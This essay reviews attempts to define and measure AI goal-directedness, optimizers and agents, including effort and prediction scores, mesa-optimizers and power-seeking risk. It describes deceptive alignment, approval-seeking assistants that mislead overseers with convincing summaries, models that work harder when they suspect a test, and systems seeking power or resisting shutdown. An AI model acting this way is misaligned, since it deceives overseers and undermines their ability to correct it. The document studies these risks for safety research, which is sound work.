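Take a mouse with one decision to make. Cheese lies to its left or its right with equal probability, and the mouse runs one way or the other. Let *U* be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The family *Q* then contains, for every probability *q*, the policy of running towards the cheese with that probability. If the mouse runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best predictor is *q* = 0.8:

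- average log-probability under the best predictor: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50
- average log-probability under random guessing: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69
- score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that runs at random scores 0. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that runs towards it 80 per cent of the time, because the goal of avoiding cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign to the score would distinguish the two cases.

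They prove that the score does not change if the utilities are multiplied by a constant or have a constant added to them, and that a system always scores zero for outcomes it cannot affect. If the tester does not know the goal, they can try many utility functions and keep the highest score, but they must restrict what the utilities can depend on. If the utilities can depend on the actions themselves, every system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, which violates the first intuition on the list.

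MacDermott and colleagues scored an agent that crosses a small grid, with a cliff along one edge, to reach a goal area. The agent always follows the best policy. When they widened the goal area from one square to three, its score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8. The agent was just as determined, but more policies now did well, so its success was weaker evidence that it was aiming at anything. When they let the method search for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed between about 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like a system with a narrower goal.

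The score applies only to the conditions in which the tester observed the system. Like the interpretive definition, it therefore does poorly on the third intuition, adaptation to change. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference sends them into different parts of the environment. The tester must also be able to run other policies in that environment, and the calculation may take too much computation for large systems.

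### A score for effort

A weak player and a careless one may lose the same number of games. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures mix up these two cases, because they treat success at a task as a sign of goal-directedness. They define it as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The formula is

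GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, a model with its measuring skill could average 18 cm, and this model averages 17 cm. Its score is 2/3 because it gains 2 of the possible 3 cm over random choice. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds towers as tall as its measuring skill allows.

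The hard part is finding out what full use of a model's abilities would achieve. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that split into parts, tested each part separately, and simulated how well a model with those skills would do on the whole. The models worked in a text-based world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, with a typical error of about 10 per cent. There were four tasks:

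- *Information gathering*: find the two tallest blocks and stack them.
- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: do the same and also build the towers, while a fifth of the actions go wrong at random and a fifth of the status messages include a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- *Combined*: do all this without being told the heights.

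Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. These models are now old, so the results are more useful for judging the method than current systems. No model was fully goal-directed on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, output a remark that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower.

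The scores differed from plain performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built about as well as expected from their separate tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the others on the full task, so they got lower scores. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just its reaction to one prompt.

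Conversation length was not the main cause of the drop. Models often do worse as the text they must handle grows, but the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the parts one at a time in a single conversation than they did on the full task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it, but encouragement did not bring it near its full ability.

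The method has two main weaknesses. It needs tasks that divide into parts, and most real work does not divide neatly. It also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that takes only one measurement may be pursuing those goals instead of slacking.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's critique

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticizes the prediction score using variations on the mouse example. If the tester removes the cheese, wandering at random becomes indistinguishable from looking for cheese. The score is zero, which is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, so a determined mouse and an indifferent one get the same score. If the tester replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it runs, random behaviour again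 looks the same as optimal behaviour. Whether the mouse counts as able to affect the outcome then depends on how the tester sets up the problem.

The missing cheese is a serious problem if the score is meant to determine whether a system *has* a goal. Okasha raises the same difficulty about a salmon swimming towards a native stream that has dried up, and considers it one reason to define goals by inner states instead of behaviour. The problem is less serious if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, which is how MacDermott and colleagues present it. They warn that a lack of evidence does not mean a lack of goal-directedness. A tester can also put the mouse in another grid.

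Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The same run through the maze may fit a mouse that wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It also may not show whether the mouse would still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. This problem arose in the cliff experiment, where the method found a narrower goal than the one the agent was built for.

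Rajcic and Søgaard next add a second mouse. If each mouse's best move depends on the other's, the causal diagram contains a loop and the original calculation no longer applies. Game theory offers substitutes, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the tester has to assume in advance whether the mice cooperate or compete. Rajcic and Søgaard think this matters a great deal because real AI systems deal with people and other AI systems.

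Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will help identify its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the test was narrow. The networks only sorted data points, and goals are hard to detect in raw weights. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked instead at the internal activity of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, while it found its way through a grid. They could tell from this activity roughly where the model placed itself and the goal square. This shows that the model represents the place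 it was told to reach, but not that it has adopted reaching it as its own goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose running many AI systems together in realistic simulations and watching how goal-directed behaviour arises, without first deciding what the goals are. Observers could look for persistence, for example, or sensitivity to norms. They admit that a simulation is useful only if it resembles the conditions in which people will use the system, and that those conditions keep changing. Observers would also still need to decide what counts as persistence, so part of the problem of defining a goal remains.

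Two testers who fix the same outcomes, environment and set of possible goals will get the same number for goal-directedness. The claim that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively is therefore too strong if it means that two testers must disagree. The objection does show that the number depends on those choices, so a regulator who used it would have to publish and defend them.

### Four hard cases

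Dennett was happy to take the intentional stance towards thermostats. Under the interpretive definition, whether a thermostat has a goal depends on how well the goal predicts its behaviour compared with a mechanical description. "It wants the room at twenty degrees" predicts the behaviour well, but so does a one-line description of the switch. A strict version of the definition, which requires the goal to predict *better* than the mechanical description, would therefore exclude the thermostat.

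The prediction score includes no such comparison. If the thermostat decides every ten minutes whether to heat the room, and one choice is always clearly better, it makes 144 decisions a day and scores 144 × 0.69, or about 100, far above the perfect mouse with its single choice. Its effort score would be 1, since it has one ability and always uses it. None of the three measures requires a system to look ahead, so each needs an extra condition, such as Shimi's requirement that the system foresee obstacles, before we can use it to draw conclusions about resistance to shutdown.

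The interpretive definition works well for a mediocre chess player who tries hard, because differences in beliefs about the position can explain why the player does worse than a champion.

The prediction score is lower for the player than for the champion because it models mistakes as random noise around the best move, with serious mistakes less likely than minor ones. But real mistakes often have a pattern. Someone who regularly overlooks long bishop moves will keep losing queens that way, and the method will count this as weaker evidence of wanting to win.

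If a tester can measure the skills separately, the effort score gives this player full marks and a bored grandmaster fewer. Arghal and colleagues examined individual mistakes by comparing each of the model's moves with the best move on the true grid and the best move on a map they had decoded from its internal activity. On average, about 58 per cent of its wrong moves were best on the decoded map, so many of its failures look like mistakes about the world rather than a lack of effort. However, editing the internal activity from which they had decoded the map did not reliably change the model's moves, so the evidence linking the map to the moves is only correlational.

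Suppose a customer prompts a travel chatbot to find the cheapest flight, and it does. Its goal may be to find cheap flights or to do whatever customers ask, and one conversation isn't enough to tell which. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can guess an animal's drives fairly safely, but are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. When a model only converses, observers also have few actions to compare with its words.

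The prediction score can separate the two goals if the tester chooses the right variables. Suppose that half the customers want the cheapest flight and half want the fastest, and that the chatbot always picks the one requested. It scores 0 for the goal "cheap flights", because it picks the cheapest flight half the time, and 0.69 for the goal "the flight matches the request". The chatbot's own text would be a poor choice of variable because, as explained earlier, any fixed way of answering gets the maximum score.

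The effort score suits this case best, since Everitt and colleagues designed it for goals given in prompts. But it could miss influences from outside the prompt. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in some grids. Their model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. They suspect the model learned from its training data that keys matter in games. The effort score would show only that the model fell short.

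Shimi wanted systems that seek approval to be near the bottom of the scale, but none of the three definitions puts them there. We may be able to predict such a system very well by assuming that it wants approval, and a system that always takes the approved action gets the highest possible prediction score.

A system that seeks its overseer's approval is hard to tell from one that wants to help. If the overseer sees everything, the helpful actions are also the approved ones, so both goals fit the system's behavior equally well. A tester needs cases where the helpful and approved actions differ, such as a programming assistant whose overseer reads only its summary of the work. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for goals about that step as for goals about the outcome. Approval depends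 on the summary, so an assistant steering towards approval will also show up as steering towards summaries of a certain kind, even if the tester never thought of approval.

The effort score could mislead testers. An assistant that can earn approval with a convincing summary may do less of the real work, and a tester would mistake its low score for laziness. An assistant that works harder when it suspects a test would look more diligent than it is.

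### Which definition for which job

The prediction score does best at *explaining danger* because of the theorem about intermediate steps. If a factory AI can increase its output only through the money it controls, then the more it steers towards output, the more it must appear to steer towards money. This result resembles the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources, but it is proved. However, the theorem covers only outcomes that the intermediate step fully controls, and the score has the drawback of ranking a thermostat above a mouse.

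For *prediction*, the interpretive definition is hard to improve on in familiar conditions, since anyone can use it without building a model of the environment. But it is imprecise, and it gives little assurance about what a system will do when conditions change. The effort score supports a more modest prediction, that a model that doesn't make a full effort on one task won't on others, and the evidence so far comes only from block-stacking tasks.

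An inspector *sorting systems for scrutiny* could use the effort score on language models today, whereas the prediction score is still limited to small grids. But the inspector would need a separate test of ability, because a model that does its best scores 1 whether it is weak or powerful. The inspector would also miss any goal that nobody had put in the prompt, which may be the kind they most want to find.

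The effort score is also the clearest target for designers. Everitt and colleagues note that developers could train models on it directly to make them more or less autonomous, and acknowledge that this could increase the risk. Training a model to score low also seems unwise because it might teach the model to hold back abilities that its developers know it has.

None of the three determines who is responsible, because none refers to the people who built or deployed the system. The effort score comes closest to being useful, because it helps identify which of the company's decisions a customer can complain about. If the AI travel agent that bought the wrong flights could compare prices well but checked only one airline, the customer can complain that the company sold a product that did not use the abilities it had. If it could not compare prices at all, the customer can complain that the company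 should not have offered it for the job.

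## Designing a definition of "optimizer"

The loose definition of "optimizer" covers both searching and steering, but a system can do one without the other. A program that looks for the shortest route through a list of cities searches without steering anything, while a thermostat steers a room's temperature without searching. Alignment researchers disagree about which one makes a system an optimizer, and their answers affect which systems the arguments about dangerous AI apply to.

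### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), worried that people might build optimizers without realising it. Suppose someone trains a neural network to control a machine and keeps the version that earns the most reward. That network might choose actions by searching for those that score well on a measure of its own, which has so far correlated with the reward. If deployed, it might steer the world toward outcomes nobody wanted. Filan hoped for a definition that people could apply to a program's source code, so they could identify an optimizer without running it.

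A common kind of definition counts a system as optimizing for an outcome if the outcome scores much higher than it would if the system were absent or acted randomly. Filan thought this was too broad. In an example from the alignment researcher Abram Demski, a cap keeps water in a bottle far better than no cap would, but it is only a rigid object that someone designed to do so. Filan's liver also greatly increases his bank balance, since he could not earn money without it, but it is not optimizing for his wealth.

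In a later note, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan pointed out that such definitions can also be too narrow. Suppose a gardener works hard to keep a lawn green, and an automatic sprinkler would take over if the gardener stopped. The lawn would be just as green without the gardener, so by this definition the gardener isn't optimizing for a green lawn.

Filan also rejected definitions based on how easily we can predict a system by assuming it has a goal, because the answer would again depend on the observer. A program would stop being an optimizer for anyone who had its source code.

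### Search inside the system

The paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" took up the bottle cap and Filan's interest in what goes on inside a system. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if

1. it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on some objective function, and
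2. it explicitly represents that objective function.

A bottle cap does not qualify as an optimizer because it runs no algorithm. The person who considered various tools and chose a cap is the optimizer. Likewise, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier itself generally does not search for anything.

Training is also a search, in which a learning algorithm such as gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to score better on an objective that programmers chose. Hubinger and colleagues call the algorithm the *base optimizer* and its objective the *base objective*. If the trained network also meets the two conditions, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective it uses is its *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) The term refers to the whole trained network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

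The mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that worked well, not one that programmers wrote. In one of the paper's examples, a program learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the program may skilfully make its way to the furniture.

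Hubinger and colleagues worried that a system might run a powerful search that nobody intended, and that the search might have the wrong objective. The second worry is the problem of inner alignment. The definition suits this problem because it separates the objective a system uses from one that merely fits its behaviour. Some objective fits any behaviour, even a brick's, so finding one that fits may tell us nothing. But a network that computes each action from the objective "reach something red" should keep pursuing red things in new surroundings. The worst case is *deceptive alignment*, in which a network with the wrong objective understands training well enough to behave as its trainers want for the time being.

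The paper also has a rough model of when training would produce a mesa-optimizer. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. Suppose that training can supply *P* bits, and that the network will face *N* situations that each need a different strategy. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of searching for itself costs *f*(*x*) bits. Training spends the rest on ready-made habits, which it must divide among the *N* situations, but the network can apply all its own searching to the situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

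(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

If *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is 10*x*, the total for five situations is 200 − *x*, so the best network does no searching. For a hundred situations, it is 10 + 0.9*x*, so the best network searches as much as training allows. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, but it shows why they expected mesa-optimizers in varied environments and suggested that training on narrow tasks might prevent them.

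They were less sure about the definition itself. According to a footnote, their real concern was a system that pushes towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search would make an objective coherent, but did not know whether search was necessary or sufficient for this.

### What "mesa-optimizer" means now

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that no existing system was a dangerous mesa-optimizer. The term has since spread, and its meaning has drifted. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) stays close to the original meaning, applying the term to a model that does some optimization of its own, such as by planning an answer instead of memorising one. It notes that this can happen in models trained only to predict the next word.

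*Institutional AI* (2026) describes mesa-optimization as learned models becoming optimizers whose objectives diverge from the training goals, though later in the same passage the objectives only "might" differ. In the 2019 paper, divergence was a risk and not part of the definition. Including it in the definition makes "aligned mesa-optimizer" a contradiction, so nobody could ask how often mesa-optimizers turn out to have the right objective. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, drops the search requirement and proposes to detect mesa-optimizers by how close they come to an ideal agent that balances curiosity with control over its surroundings.

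Machine-learning researchers also use "mesa-optimization" for something that need not be dangerous. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, cites work by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues on mesa-optimization in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In that work, the term refers to procedures inside a network that, for instance, fit a small model to the examples in a prompt. Finding such a procedure shows that the network runs an optimization algorithm, but not that it has goals about the world.

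Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, drew much the same distinction soon after it came out. His *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) separates systems that solve an optimization problem, such as a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, from systems that push their environment in some direction, as people do. The earlier paper's definition covers systems of the first kind, even when they are harmless.

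### Flint's definition by effect

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) is about the second kind. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite disturbances.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to make (*x*² − 2)² smaller. If you change the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if you tampered with them this way. A team of builders is robust in the same way, because if someone knocks down a wall at night, they rebuild it the next day. Billiard balls are not robust, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. Neither is a satellite, which stays in its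 new orbit after a push.

A ball in a valley, however, is an optimizing system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if you nudge it on the way. Flint considers this a weak case because a small barrier would stop the ball. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree, which depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be.

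The bottle cap doesn't qualify because the system never moves from a larger set of configurations to a smaller one. Water inside the bottle stays inside, but a spilled drop doesn't go back in.

Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is an optimizer. A person earning a living, together with the economy around them, is an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. But such systems do not always divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A tree grows towards its full size even after someone cuts off its branches, and no part of it directs this growth. This makes the definition a poor guide to responsibility. If a delivery robot keeps blocking a fire exit, the people affected want to know whether the robot, its software or the warehouse layout is at fault, but Flint's definition applies only to the three together.

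It also includes many things that have nothing to do with AI. A reviewer of the essay objected that pandemics, runaway global warming and the collapse of the vacuum in a particle accelerator would all count as risks from optimization, though they need very different solutions. *Defining optimization*, an online reference page, uses "boring optimization" for simple physical systems that settle into a stable state. According to the page, most attempts at a definition include these systems, although people usually care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive.

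The forum entry *Optimization*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, explains why a chess program such as Stockfish is more of an optimizer than a rolling ball. Stockfish's result is easier to predict than its moves. A ball's next movement on a complicated mountain is easier to predict than where it ends up, and we do best by following the slope step by step. If we assumed that the ball was heading for the bottom, we would wrongly expect it to avoid the pits on the way. Flint would rank the two in the same order, but Yudkowsky calls optimization a viewpoint that we take on a process, so his account depends on the observer, which Filan wanted to avoid.

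### Selection and control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) in response to the first posts about mesa-optimizers. He thinks people use "optimizer" for two different things. A *selection* process, such as training a neural network, can try any of the options and get feedback on each one, and only its final choice matters. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, has only one chance. It adjusts its course as information comes in, and every adjustment affects what it can do next.

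Yudkowsky measures optimization by how unlikely the result would be without it, so picking a one-in-a-million option takes log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits. For a selection process, we can list the options and count how many are at least as good as the one chosen. But a guided missile takes only one path, so we have to decide which other paths it might have taken. The number of bits depends on whether we compare it with missiles that fly straight on or with missiles whose fins move at random.

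The 2019 definition of "optimizer" covers selection but not control. Demski agrees that bottle caps are not a concern, but points out that the definition excludes much more powerful things. Plants achieve complicated results without any explicit target. A guided missile may represent its target and the world around it, but it would have no goal in the 2019 sense if it steered by a formula instead of a search.

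A chess program is a controller, because each move affects the rest of the game, and it also uses selection, choosing each move by comparing many possible continuations. Demski says this is the best way known to build a powerful controller, but suspects that controllers become agent-like before they use selection in this way.

Demski does not consider the distinction between selection and control precise, and he ends up wondering whether they are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. One reader doubted that the distinction helps much in predicting what a system will do, since a robot built on one strategy can imitate a robot built on another.

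### A network that runs on habits

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Matthew Barnett describes a simple network that learns to play a game with keys and chests. The network learns to go to the nearest key because that is a good way to earn reward in training. It follows the wall until a key comes into view and then moves towards it, without planning a route. If someone moves it to a game in which keys are worthless, it may go on collecting them, which is the same kind of failure as in the maze with blue doors. But the network does not search and has no explicit objective, so it is not a mesa-optimizer. Barnett adds that humans are not mesa-optimizers either, because most of what we do is habit, even though humans are the standard example in arguments about mesa-optimization.

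Several people replied that humans do search at times, and that this is enough. One of them imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape, Bob works on it for an hour a day, and Carol never thinks about it. Bob's life looks much like Carol's, but a prison has to guard against him almost as carefully as against Alice. On this view, a system can be dangerous if explicit search explains even a modest part of its behaviour.

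This reply works for humans but not for the key-seeking network, which never searches. The network is an example of what Shimi feared in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, that the concept of a mesa-optimizer is too narrow to cover all the problematic models. One of the 2019 paper's authors largely conceded the point in reply to Barnett. His main claim was that a system's own goals can differ from the reward, and he was happy to drop the claim that such systems are optimizers.

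Whether a system searches may still affect how bad its failure is. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) distinguishes systems that predict how to achieve an outcome from systems that selection has shaped to achieve it. Predictive systems tend to keep reaching their goal in new conditions, whereas selected systems tend to generalise poorly. The key-seeking network might get stuck in a maze without walls to follow, where a planner would find another way. If this is generally true, the 2019 definition leaves out many harmful systems but includes the ones that will be hardest to stop. But selected systems can also cause serious harm, as bacteria do when they become resistant to antibiotics without predicting anything.

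### Changing one clause at a time

The table shows what each definition includes. The third and fifth rows each change a single clause of the row above.

| Definition | Bottle cap | Ball in a valley | Thermostat with a dial | Chess program | Key-seeking network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is better than without the system | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Searches for what scores high on an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | no | no | no | yes | no |
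| Acts on an explicit objective, with or without search | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Moves to a small target set despite disturbance (Flint) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, and a tiny change can give it a new target | no | no | yes | yes | unclear |
| Selection or control (Demski) | neither | neither | control | both | control |

The chess program fits Flint's definition only when it is stronger than its opponent, because otherwise it does not win from most positions.

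If we drop the search clause from the 2019 definition, thermostats and guided missiles count as optimizers, but the key-seeking network still does not. To include the network, we would also have to drop the requirement for an explicit objective, and we would be back to asking whether the system behaves as if it had a goal.

The fifth row uses a property that Flint calls *retargetability*. A small change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase somewhere else, but no small change will make a ball roll to a different spot. Requiring this property would exclude the ball and probably most of the physical processes that the reviewer complained about. However, the network's habits might be spread over thousands of weights, with no single place to change the target. The requirement could then also exclude the kind of system that makes a definition by effect attractive.

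The word "small" in Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap, which would otherwise count because the water stays in the bottle however much you shake it. But Flint doesn't specify how small the target set must be, so a bottle with a rim that drains spilled drops back inside would technically be an optimizing system.

The 2019 definition is best for explaining why a network might skilfully pursue the wrong objective, and for predicting what it will do in new conditions if we know that objective. Researchers can also use the definition to look inside a network for a distinct search procedure with an explicit objective. If there is one, they might be able to find the objective and read it. But if they find none, they cannot conclude that the network is safe, as the key-seeking network shows.

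The definition is hard to apply for now. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that the limits of interpretability and the lack of a precise general definition of "optimizer" would make it hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that people could check without running the system.

An inspector who has to sort systems today would do better with Flint's definition, because applying it requires only disturbing a system and watching whether it recovers. The inspector could rank systems by how much disturbance they withstand, and give less attention to those that affect only a chessboard or the temperature of a room. But the inspector would have to run the systems to test them, which Filan hoped to avoid, and the results would cover only the disturbances the inspector thought to try.

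## Designing a definition of "agent"

Flint's definition can show that a robot, its software and its warehouse together steer towards some outcome, but not which of them is the agent. People who want to predict, stop or blame a system often need to know this. Several researchers have defined "agent" for a stated purpose, and their definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes.

### A profile of risky systems

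Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assesses the argument that advanced AI systems might seek power over people and permanently disempower humanity. He does not try to settle what an agent is. Instead he lists three properties that would make a system dangerous in this particular way:

- *Advanced capability*: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
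- *Agentic planning*: it pursues objectives by drawing up plans, using some model of how the world works, and then carrying them out.
- *Strategic awareness*: the model behind its plans is accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings.

Each property supports a step in the argument. Without advanced capability, a system that sought power would probably not get much. Without planning, it would have no use for power as a means to an end, and without strategic awareness, it could not work out that power would help. The profile also includes the condition the safety inspector needed for Stockfish. AlphaGo makes plans, but it models only a Go board, so it is not strategically aware. Carlsmith thought the same of self-driving cars.

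He says agentic planning is not very different from plain agency, but he prefers to stress planning because people use "trying" so loosely. We might say that a microwave is trying to warm the food, but we would hardly say that it is planning to.

In other respects his definition requires less than earlier ones did. A system does not need an explicit objective function, which the 2019 definition of an optimizer required, and it does not have to plan all the time. Its workings only have to be close enough to planning that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans. Even a system that can only answer questions may qualify. A system that merely writes out plans, such as a chatbot asked for a business plan, does not qualify unless it writes them to promote objectives of its own.

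Carlsmith considers dropping words like "agent" and "objective" and talking only about AI systems that cause catastrophes. This would be simpler, but he points out that we would still need a reason to expect catastrophes. He thinks the strongest reason is that systems which plan towards objectives will often find power useful.

The profile is harder to use for sorting systems. He was unsure whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, represents the long-term consequences of its moves or only behaves as if it did. The rough test he suggests for strategic awareness is whether the system could work out, about as well as a person, what would follow from resisting shutdown or getting more computing power. Today's chatbots can answer such questions, but it is still unclear whether they use the answers when they make plans. He also warns that "muddyness about abstractions"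 in this area is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

### A test that changes the consequences

Carlsmith's profile assumes that we already know which system to examine. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) aim to find the agents in a system by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

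Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the other side the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by ending up on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there. The chance is

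*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter can now change the ice, the cheese or both:

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
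| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

Suppose one mouse follows the last column and another always runs right. They behave identically under the conditions in the first row, so both would get the same prediction score, which uses only observed behaviour. They behave differently when the experimenter moves the cheese and gives each mouse a chance to learn about the move, for example over many trials.

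Further experiments show why the mouse adapts. If the experimenter gives out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants cheese will stop reacting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. If the ice is so slippery that the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it ends up, the mouse will also stop reacting to the location of the cheese, which shows that it had been changing its choice for the sake of the effects.

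Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm that works out which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which agent each belongs to. They prove that it is correct under five assumptions, including that every agent always chooses the best policy available to it and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Few real systems will meet these conditions, but researchers can still use the algorithm as a thought experiment to check a safety analysis.

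One proposal for stopping a content recommendation system from manipulating its users is to reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that the system would then have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if engineers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model's predictions, and then the system's policy. By the adaptation test, the system may therefore be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

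Under this test, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. The same applies to a network that no longer learns after training. Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight, since simple systems often get their goal-directedness from the process that made them. But it is awkward for an inspector, since the finished product is what a company releases and what might do harm. The network that learned to collect keys would not count as an agent on its own, even if it kept collecting worthless keys.

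Language models are harder to classify. Their weights are usually fixed after training, but a model may change what it does if a user tells it in a prompt that a tool now works differently. Whether this counts as a new policy or as the old policy responding to a new input depends on how the experimenter sets up the variables. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on that choice. If the experimenter left the cheese out of the causal model, for instance, the algorithm would label the mouse's position as its goal.

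The adaptation test is connected to Carlsmith's requirement that a system plan with models of the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes a doctor whose patients have diseases that an outside observer cannot see. The observer can see only how the doctor's treatment policy changes when, for example, one disease disappears from the population. In simulations, observing the policy under enough such changes revealed how common the diseases were and whether one caused the other. The recovered causal structure was highly accurate even when the doctor's choices were well short of the best. A system that adapts well to many changes must therefore contain something equivalent to a causal model. Bellot and colleagues' limit on predicting a system, described earlier, applies to an observer who has watched it only in its training conditions, and an observer who can change those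 conditions learns far more.

### Agency in five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, does not reduce agency to one test. He rates a system on five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness*: it seeks certain states in many situations and maintains them when something disturbs it. At a higher level, it chooses actions by working out the value of their outcomes instead of following habits.
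- *Autonomy*: it becomes active without a prompt, and relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.
- *Efficacy*: it affects the world without needing a person to act for it.
- *Planning*: it makes decisions that depend on one another, over a long period.
- *Intentionality*: it acts for reasons. On Dung's account, a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or reject them.

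One system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A cat is more autonomous and more efficacious than a chess program, but the program plans further ahead, so neither has more agency overall. Dung thinks any agency requires a minimal degree of goal-directedness, which bacteria have and pocket calculators lack. For an inspector, a system's profile across the dimensions is useful, but a yes-or-no reading of the account is not, because it would count all living things as agents.

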